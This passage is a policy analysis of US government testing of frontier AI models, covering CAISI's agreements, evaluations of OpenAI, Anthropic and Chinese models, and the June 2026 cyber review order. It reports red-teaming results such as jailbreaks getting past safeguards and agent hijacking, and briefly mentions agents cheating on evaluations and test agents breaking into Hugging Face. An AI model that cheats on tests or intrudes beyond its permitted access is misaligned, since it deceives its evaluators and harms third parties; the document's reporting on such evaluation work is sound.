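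The center's job did not change with its name. Its mandate on the NIST website matches Lutnick's list of June 2025 almost word for word, except that it replaces "AI" with "SI" and omits the references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so CAISSI's subject is also the same. NIST still mixes the two terms, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that other agencies do too.

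On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the center in law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Supporters argue that a new secretary who disliked the center couldn't close it if it existed by law, and that it could recruit people who want job security. Congress could also specify who appoints the director and what the center must publish. Companies want the center to last too. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

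The objections to passing a statute now are less familiar but have some merit. The federal government has not settled whether Commerce or the security agencies should assess the most powerful models, and a statute might make the wrong choice harder to reverse. It might also entrench the awkward pairing of testing American companies with defending them abroad. People who fear licensing can add that a permanent testing center would be an obvious place to run it later. And an authorization does not itself provide money, so Congress could pass the bill and still appropriate only $10 million, or nothing.

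The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" alone. If a permanent center kept its results secret, the public would still have to rely on that faith.

On balance, the case for a statute is stronger, because the center's worst problems since 2025 have come from how easily officials could rearrange it. The bill would help most if it protected the director and required at least some publication. But making the center permanent would not require developers to submit models. Until Congress gives it the power to compel testing, the center can test an American company's unreleased model only if the company agrees.

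## Testing a model under a voluntary agreement

Few government tests are as well documented from beginning to end as that of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let the AI Safety Institute test its major new models. American and British testers examined o1 and reported their findings to OpenAI before the company released the model on December 5. They published a summary later that month.

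### What the companies signed

According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would receive major new models before and after release. The institute and each company would also study how to measure a model's abilities and reduce its risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

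A memorandum of understanding usually records what two sides intend, and Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the two companies' memoranda as not legally binding. As FedScoop pointed out, they still went further than the safety commitments that 16 companies had made to the Biden White House, because they let officials examine the models themselves.

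The full texts aren't known to be public. The announcement leaves open what counts as a "major" model, how long the testers get, and who decides whether to publish. (The June 2026 order at least has a figure for access, up to 30 days.)

On May 5, 2026, CAISI, the institute's successor, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the older partnerships "have been renegotiated". According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson confirmed the work with OpenAI and Anthropic was continuing under updated memoranda. The announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering an order on AI and cybersecurity that might require new models to be cleared before release. Companies that feared compulsory testing had a good reason to sign a voluntary agreement.

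The 2026 agreements allow testing in classified facilities, and NIST said they leave room to adapt as AI changes. NIST's stated purpose for the agreements shifted from mostly safety in 2024 to national security and "the state of international AI competition" in 2026. Later in May 2026, Commerce removed without explanation a section of its website about the three new agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

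Neither announcement prohibits a company from withholding a model, refusing to provide a version without safeguards, or ignoring the testers' advice. CAISI doesn't appear to have to test any model, and it can keep the results private.

### Access with and without safeguards

CAISI calls a model's trained refusals model-level safeguards. The separate programs that screen what users type and what the model answers are system-level safeguards.

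CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the center tested the American models it used for comparison. CAISI measured their capabilities with the system-level safeguards turned off, then used the public versions to measure how well the protections worked. It accessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so it didn't need copies of their weights.

CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place throughout its testing. Its capability scores therefore fall somewhere between what an ordinary customer can get from the model and what a thief could get by stealing the weights and training the refusals away. This could matter in a hacking test, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it.

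### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The American and British institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, in the fall of 2024. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Publicly available jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards in most cases.

The American hacking test used 40 public "capture the flag" puzzles. In each one, the model must break into a vulnerable program and prove it did so by producing a string of text hidden inside. Claude solved 32.5% of the puzzles, and OpenAI's o1-preview solved 35%.

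For o1, the testers covered all of those areas except safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 18 of the same 40 puzzles, or 45%, while the best comparison model solved 14. With only 40 puzzles, the 45% score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The pattern of answers is better evidence than the percentages, because o1 solved every puzzle that any comparison model had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had. On tasks that involved improving other AI models, o1 scored 48%, one percentage point below the best comparison model.

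Both institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. They gave the results to the developers before release, and neither test is known to have delayed a release.

No comparable government report on an unreleased American model has become public since. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but only a handful are public.

### What the developers changed

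In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described their work with the government testers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers more than a year of tests for hacking, chemical and biological abilities, and later tests of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser and other software for its user. CAISI got early access to learn how the product worked, then attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of getting the report.

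Anthropic wrote that it restructured its safeguards in response to one jailbreak the testers found, because a narrow patch would have left the underlying weakness in place. NIST credited CAISI's research and evaluations with UK AISI for both companies' improvements. UK AISI says the work is meant to teach governments about AI's risks and help developers secure their systems.

The companies chose which findings to describe, so there is no way to tell how many others they received but did not act on. Still, fixing a flaw in a product already in use is a more concrete result than anything known to have come from the 2024 survey. Transformer concludes that American vetting "has little influence over real outcomes". That seems right about release decisions but too harsh about security flaws.

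Security flaws are easier to deal with than dangerous capabilities because a developer can patch them without making the product worse. If testers find that a model is very good at breaking into computers, the same skill probably makes it good at ordinary programming, and removing it would cost the company sales. The company could instead strengthen safeguards, offer the model to fewer customers or delay its release, and the agreements leave that choice to the company.

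### Testing Chinese models without an agreement

Most of CAISI's public results concern Chinese companies, partly because CAISI can test open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights, without anyone's consent.

The first large report came out on September 30, 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. These are the main results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*:

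- The best American model solved over 20% more hacking and software tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, the best of the three.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.
- Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work, an attack called agent hijacking.
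- With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%. CAISI also asked Kimi K2 Thinking political questions in four languages. Its answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the overlap.

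CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that summer. Its scores for them and for three American models, in percent, include these:

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into working attacks | 21 | No result | 38 | 41 | 57 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard hacking puzzles | 39 | 32 (partly estimated) | 48 | 71 | 66 |
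| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 42 | 44 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real bugs | 75 | 74 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91 | 90 | 91 | 96 | 93 |

Little gap remains on the science questions, but on ExploitBench, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2.

The security results for GLM-5.2 were mixed. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working attacks with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can remove its refusals.

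The fastest report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came out seven days after Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026. Moonshot hadn't yet published the weights, and the hosting arrangements limited the testers to a few evaluations. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The strongest models did that on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

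The testers also tried K3 on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The route through it had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts.

### How CAISI turns scores into months

CAISI often sums up a model by how far it trails the American frontier. The method comes from school testing, where it helps to compare students who have answered different questions. CAISI gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that

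probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, and rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) put GPT-5.5 at 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

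CAISI measures how many months a model lags by finding when American models reached the same level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched a model six months older, but in hacking it matched one only four months older.

The formula treats ability as a single quantity, so a mediocre model with one dangerous skill would get a mediocre score. CAISI partly addresses this by fitting a separate scale for hacking, but it has published none for biology.

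The result also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models that were only two months old. CAISI's suite included tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported, as well as non-public tasks that V4 Pro was less likely to have been trained on. The eight-month figure is therefore more believable.

### Objections to the DeepSeek report

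Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the September 2025 report as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also has to defend American developers abroad, so readers had reason to wonder whether it had chosen comparisons that would support that conclusion.

The results don't look rigged. CAISI said in the V4 Pro report that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and had not chosen them by their results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. And it published a finding that was probably unwelcome to Lutnick: V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% less expensive to 41% more expensive. Seven months earlier, the cost comparison had favored the American side.

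The comparison of safeguards is more open to dispute. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the public versions of the American models with their screening programs on, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no such programs added. The Chinese companies' own services might do better, and CAISI warns that their results could differ. The comparison is fair for a business that wants to host the model itself, which is a common reason to choose an open-weight model, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to use DeepSeek's app.

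NIST's main findings in 2025 also did not include a backdoor, although CAISI's job includes looking for hidden malicious behavior. Models that are easy to hijack are a real risk to the businesses using them, but that is a different charge from sabotage by the developer. Lutnick did not clearly distinguish the two when he spoke of danger.

Others complained that results were published too slowly. A former State Department official, writing for Just Security, recalls that the center tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because Commerce's leaders couldn't decide what to do. R1 came out in January 2025, and the public report appeared in September. The official cites the Kimi K3 assessment as evidence that the government can publish within days when it has clear direction.

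### What these tests can establish

A model's score depends partly on how hard testers work to get the best performance from it. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a mathematics prompt that Z.ai recommends, which mostly tells the model how to format its answer, scores rose by 5–10%. This suggests that an attacker who spends months on prompts and tools could gain considerably more.

K3's average of 17 steps out of 32 can understate the risk, because an attacker needs only one complete success. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one complete success. That rate is estimated from a single success, so the true rate could be well above or below it.

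Other features of the tests exaggerate the danger. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included a route for the attacker. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access. An AI agent may also cheat, for example by finding a puzzle's published solution, and CAISI discusses cheating in agent evaluations on its research blog.

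Small differences between scores deserve little weight. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report on K3 two weeks later, although both tests used the same 41 flaws. Neither institute explains the change, which is larger than the margin of error CAISI gave for the first score.

Comparing a new model with its rivals shows whether it is ahead of them, but not whether any of them is safe to release. The network test is more useful for judging safety because its result can be compared with the expert's 20 hours, though that comparison doesn't establish how much risk is too much. NIST's guidance and the agreements both leave that judgment to developers, and the agreements give CAISI no known power to delay a release.

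### The instruction to stop publishing

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the June 2026 order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's account of the story, the officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and the pause was to last while the administration carried out the order. Some people in the administration thought the order had a new group doing work that CAISI already did. Hsiao attributes the Journal's story to several people familiar with the matter.

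The government has published no such instruction and given no public reason for one. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, raised the reports of a halt in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Budd, 2026). His office made his request public four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). The White House also didn't answer specific questions about the center that November, ABC News reported. It pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI's risks that he had requested from his science advisers.

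The evidence for the halt comes from anonymous sources, but no official denial is known, and the publication record mostly fits. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 8, and NIST released it on July 17. The Kimi K3 assessment followed on July 23, with an update on August 12. Both assessments concern Chinese models and came out after the reported instruction. The instruction may have covered only American models, or officials may have made exceptions. No later model assessment is known to have appeared by late November, when the center's page on the NIST website still showed GLM-5.2 among its news.

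The center has stopped publishing results, but on November 24 it released a draft on methods, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ABC News's November 8 report that the center had stopped publishing its research is therefore a little too broad.

CAISI had stopped publishing some results more than a month before the reported halt. Its May 1 report on V4 Pro left out the political questions it had asked DeepSeek's earlier models and Kimi K2. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic representative from California, complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI no longer published findings on content manipulation in Chinese models. CAISI may still run those tests privately.

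There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed report on an unreleased model could tell criminals which product to wait for and what to use it for. But the two July reports gave hacking scores for leading American models with their screening programs off, so the administration evidently thought some results were safe to publish. Taylor (2026), who set up the center at NIST and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that safety benchmarks should be public and interpretable. That needn't mean publishing every question, since CAISI has already published a PortBench score while keeping the tasks private.

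The halt mostly affects people outside government and the tested company. A hospital or a foreign ally choosing a model has to rely on what developers publish about their own models. Outsiders had seen no new government report on an unreleased American model since the one on o1, so for those models they lost less than the headlines suggested.

### How far the agreements bind anyone

The agreements cover only the testing body and the companies that signed them, so a new company could build a frontier model without ever hearing from CAISI.

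The agreements are based on consent rather than a statute, and signing one creates at most a promise to cooperate. The public announcements of the 2026 agreements don't mention any firmer obligation, such as a duty to keep information confidential, though the texts may contain one.

A company that refuses a test faces no stated penalty, though it loses free help from government specialists and perhaps some goodwill in Washington.

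Either side could probably leave an agreement with little notice, but outsiders can't be sure without seeing the text. The terms have already proved easy to change. By May 2026, NIST and the first two companies had renegotiated their agreements without a public draft, a comment period or a vote.

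## Submitting a model for pre-release review under the June 2026 order

CAISI's agreements already gave the government an early look at the leading developers' models. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a second voluntary route. The National Security Agency (NSA) has the deciding role in this route, which concerns only models' skill at cyber operations. Officials finished a framework with the details in August but didn't publish it, so a developer that missed the briefings has had little guidance beyond one short section of the order.

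### What prompted the order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model strikingly good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, but withheld it from wide release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* identifies Mythos as the trigger for the June order.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told a hearing on June 11 that, according to the general who heads the NSA, Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. A US official later confirmed a smaller claim, that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). More than 100 cybersecurity experts wrote to the government in June that the Mythos models were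 good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely good. If they were right, the government needed a test for every developer's models, not just a special arrangement with Anthropic.

Officials disagreed about how far to go, and by early May some wanted the government to get new models first but have no power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), citing The Information, reports that on May 19 the national cyber director's office briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller developer, Reflection AI, on a draft order that Trump might sign as soon as May 21.

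Trump called off the May 21 signing, and the order he signed in June cut the maximum access period from the draft's 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The other notable change added the secretary of commerce to the list of people to consult. The basic design stayed the same, so Trump, who had worried about slowing American companies down, accepted the review once it was shorter.

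### Taking a model through section 3

A developer first asks the government whether its model qualifies as a "covered frontier model", and can do so while the model is still under development. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register, does not name an office to ask or set a deadline for an answer.

Whether a model qualifies for review depends on a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities. The Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments had 60 days to develop the benchmark and set the qualifying threshold. The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets it, and must consult the national cyber director, the White House science adviser, the head of the government's civilian cyber defense agency and, where appropriate, other defense officials.

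Read literally, the order has the NSA director set the threshold but does not specify who compares each model with it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes the order to mean that the director also decides which models qualify. That is the natural arrangement, though another office could make the comparison without violating the order. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might learn that its model qualifies but not by how much or on which tasks.

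If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The order makes this access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The limits on use merit legal review because an agency that hacks foreign computers could use a model skilled at hacking in its own operations, and only those limits would prevent it. The Congressional Research Service warns that developers who take part may also face probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of their own red-teaming.

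The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, so that defenders can find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers get the model's help. Another section of the order gives examples of organizations that might need such help, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

Section 3 does not require a developer to fix anything the testers find, and it gives officials no power to extend the 30 days or stop a release.

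### A release calendar

The 30 days are counted back from the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government is evidently the first trusted partner. Many reports describe the deadline differently. The Associated Press wrote of vetting for up to a month before public release, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also describes previews before models reach the public. The Congressional Research Service follows the order's wording.

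The difference can be large. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on November 4, 2026, and to the public four weeks later:

| Date | Developer | Government |
|---|---|---|
| September 14 | Asks whether its unfinished model qualifies | Compares the model with the classified threshold |
| October 5 | Provides access to the model | Begins up to 30 days of testing |
| November 4 | Releases the model to trusted partners | Has helped choose them |
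| December 2 | Releases the model to the public | Has no stated role |

Officials would have the model 58 days before the public. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release, testing would begin on November 2, and officials would have the model only two days before the partners. Under the May draft, assuming it counted back from the release to partners, the developer would have had to provide access by August 6. Under the 14-day period that some in industry wanted, the deadline would have been October 21.

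Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered five days would still meet the order's terms. The order gives no date to count from if a developer skips the trusted partners and releases the model to everyone at once. The sensible reading is that the partners would get the model on the same day as everyone else, and the 30 days would be counted back from that day.

The calendar also creates a practical problem. If the developer keeps training the model during October, the test results will describe a version it no longer plans to sell. If it stops, the finished model will earn nothing for two months while competitors catch up.

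### A framework few people have read

The order gave officials until August 1 to design the framework with developers. On August 3 a White House official said they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

The next day White House staff went through the framework with a group of companies. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that smaller and open-source developers were generally left out. Both accounts can be true if only a few smaller companies were invited.

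Even those who attended can't easily check what the framework requires. Staff did not let them scan or photograph the final document, according to Axios' *Scoop* (September 9, 2026), so they have largely had to rely on memory.

What outsiders know comes mostly from anonymous sources. These are the main points in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a story published on the day of the meeting:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but it clearly defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk".
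- It excludes open models, and nothing in it restricts them once their developers have released them.
- The government would keep submitted models in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.
- Several officials would take part in the review instead of a single agency.
- Officials want models that are as close as possible to release.

Axios also reported that the framework would limit employees' access to a model during the 30 days. Nolan reads this as a limit on the developer's own staff. That would be a serious burden, since developers often use their unreleased models for their own work. But the order asks for insider-risk rules on government access, so the limit may instead apply to the people who handle the government's copy. Neither reading can be confirmed without the framework's text.

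In September, companies still didn't know whom to contact, who would review their models or exactly which models counted. One source told Axios that the government had defined them, in effect, by telling developers "you know what I mean". The final copy also had no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models.

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The White House official told Axios that the government doesn't have to broadcast something to everyone just because it is unclassified. That is true, but it isn't a reason for secrecy, and critics could fairly ask what harm it would do to publish the name of an office and the terms of a nondisclosure agreement.

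On October 13 the framework was still unpublished, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, and no later publication is known.

Developers seem to have used the review process. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but didn't name the companies taking part in the new testing program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then called the voluntary review of the company's GPT-6 Astra a "productive process" (Axios, 2026, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*). His praise is weak evidence that the process works well, because OpenAI was about to release Astra and he was speaking at a conference where Commerce Secretary Lutnick interviewed him, less than three months after Lutnick's letter had taken a rival's models off the market.

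### Whether this is licensing in practice

Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause does not affect officials' powers under other laws, as the letter to Anthropic showed, and the order's general provisions expressly preserve those powers.

Critics base their case on what the government did to particular models that summer:

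| Model | Government action | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Export-control letter on June 12 | Anthropic shut both off for everyone; selected partners regained Mythos 5 from June 26 |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Request for a limited release | Selected partners only from June 26 to July 9 |
| 3.5 Flash Cyber (Google) | Early access | No known delay |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Voluntary review | OpenAI slowed the release itself, then released the model on September 3 |

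Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. A person close to the company said the government had helped test the model and had approved its release, the Miami Herald reported. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to shut the model off.

Commerce claimed two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026): a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The firm calls Commerce's reading of both novel. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that are still on its website, Commerce had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter.

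On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The second letter contained nothing about exemptions for Fable 5. Forlini reported that by early August Anthropic had strengthened the models' security with the government's help and that both were available again.

OpenAI's case looks more like a permit. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first, and calls this the first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed and described the limit as a short-term step. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing wasn't a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (quoted in teiss). On July 8 the administration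 gave OpenAI what Axios called a green light, and the company released the model widely the next day.

The government's standard is hard to infer from these cases. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of the company's "critical" level for cyber risk because, in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but no working one. The government still asked for a limited release. Astra did reach the critical level, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), but there is no known request to restrict it to selected partners. Officials haven't explained why they treated the two models differently, though they may have had good reasons, since by the time of Astra OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and the framework was finished.

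Astra is also the best evidence against the critics. In August, OpenAI said its tests could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model, and it slowed development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's own safety rules required this, and that a White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily. Without that report, an outsider might have attributed the delay to the government.

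Some critics also fear that the framework will stop developers from sharing unreleased models with foreign governments' testers. Conner lists this as an open question, and in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The June 12 letter covered every foreign person, which by its wording included British officials. But Britain's AI Security Institute tested both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, according to Nolan, with important safety filters off. The worry is reasonable, because an ally can't plan its testing around an unpublished rule, but so far it is based on an unanswered question, and no refusal under the framework is known.

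People who disagree about most AI policy have called the arrangement licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who testified against Biden's order in 2024, told Nolan that Trump's version seemed likely to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome". *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a policy group, argues that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing system but contends that the steps together amount to one. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and wants Congress to allow this temporarily, with disclosure and court review.

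The administration's first defense of the order is that review is voluntary. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep America ahead. There is also a legal argument that the order doesn't amount to licensing, because it invokes no statute that could support a compulsory permit. Just Security expects that courts would immediately block an attempt to impose one, but that is little help to a developer that is about to launch a product and can't wait for a ruling.

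The critics are mostly right about June and July, when two of the three leading developers could not freely sell their newest models until officials were satisfied. There is much less evidence since August, and no publicly known case of the government holding back a release under the finished framework.

The government's actions in June may have been closer to an informal veto than to licensing. A company that applies for a license can read the conditions, and it gets a decision that it can rely on and appeal. If the Miami Herald's source is right, Anthropic got an approval that lasted three days. A licensing system would also treat similar models alike, but according to Lawfare, the government had no plans to put the same controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. Section 3 gives officials no power to veto a release, so the veto came from export law and the companies' fear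 of offending the government.

### One agency with a classified threshold

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who has proposed a civilian regulator, objects that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Under the order, the head of one intelligence agency sets a secret threshold and may also decide which models pass it. A developer that disagrees with the result cannot appeal it.

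The NSA also has its own interests. It has reason to want dangerous models held back because it protects classified networks, but it also spies on foreign networks and so has reason to want those models for itself. The case for giving it the job is that few other agencies know as much about what skilled attackers can do, and that a benchmark based on secret techniques has to stay secret.

Several officials would reportedly have a role in each review, which would help check the NSA, although it's unclear whether any of them could overrule it. The Commerce Department would be an obvious check because it houses CAISI. The order requires officials to consult Commerce on designing the process, but doesn't include it among those the NSA director must consult about the threshold.

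The Congressional Research Service warns that putting sensitive details of the best models into federal systems gives hackers a reason to attack those systems. Critics of Biden's reporting requirement made a similar point about stored questionnaire answers, and a copy of a model would be worth far more to a thief.

### Secrecy and the size of the company

Twenty-eight organizations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. They included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may have to withhold some parts. It argues that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and help them capture their regulator.

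Many smaller companies may not need the rules yet, because their models probably aren't advanced enough to be covered. As they catch up, they would be at a disadvantage, because a developer that has never seen the framework can't plan a release around it, while its larger rivals helped edit the draft and know roughly what officials expect. Semafor noted that companies outside the briefings would face a complicated choice about whether to take part.

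Developers of open models avoid the delay by being left out, but Nolan reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Chinese developers may benefit too, since they publish many of the best open models. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, replies in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a voluntary framework was never the right tool for Chinese models, and that the government can restrict them through trade and purchasing rules.

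That is a fair answer about China, but it doesn't explain why American open models are excluded. Nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. The order's definition depends on hacking skill and makes no exception for open models. If the leaks are accurate, a developer whose model exceeded the NSA's threshold could avoid the review by releasing its weights publicly.

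### Only hacking counts

Biden's 2024 memorandum had assigned tests for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. Section 3 of the order covers only cyber risks. The narrow scope makes some sense because Mythos had just made hacking the urgent problem, and the government can use 30 days' notice of a hacking model to patch its own systems, for example. A month's warning that a chatbot can help make a pathogen is harder to use. But if a harm is harder to prepare for, there is more reason to fix the model before release, and section 3 assigns nobody to look for that harm. The reported phrase "national security risks" might cover biology, though officials who read it that way would be going beyond the benchmark that the order describes.

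The order also ties the review to release, so it does not cover what a model does before then. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even if OpenAI had participated fully, the testers might not have had the model by that point. If a developer only uses a model internally, the 30 days never begin.

### How far the order binds a developer

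Section 3 of the order assigns duties only to officials and cites no statute. A developer takes on obligations only if it signs terms for access, and the terms listed in the order would mostly restrict the government.

Declining to take part carries no stated penalty. A source told Axios that companies take part because they want to be in the government's "good graces". Since June 12, they have also had Anthropic's example to consider. If the account of Fable 5's approval is correct, a company that cooperates could still be treated as Anthropic was.

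A president can end the order with a signature. Officials could change the framework even more easily, and the public would have no earlier text to compare with the new version. The classified benchmark would probably outlast both, because the NSA would still want to know how well new models can hack.

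## Holding companies to promises made at the White House

The review under the June 2026 order starts only when a developer plans to release a model, and it covers only hacking. In July 2023 and again in September 2026, the White House also got companies to promise publicly that they would test and control their own models. No statute backs either set of promises, so their value depends a good deal on whether outsiders can tell when a company has broken a promise.

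### The commitments of July 2023

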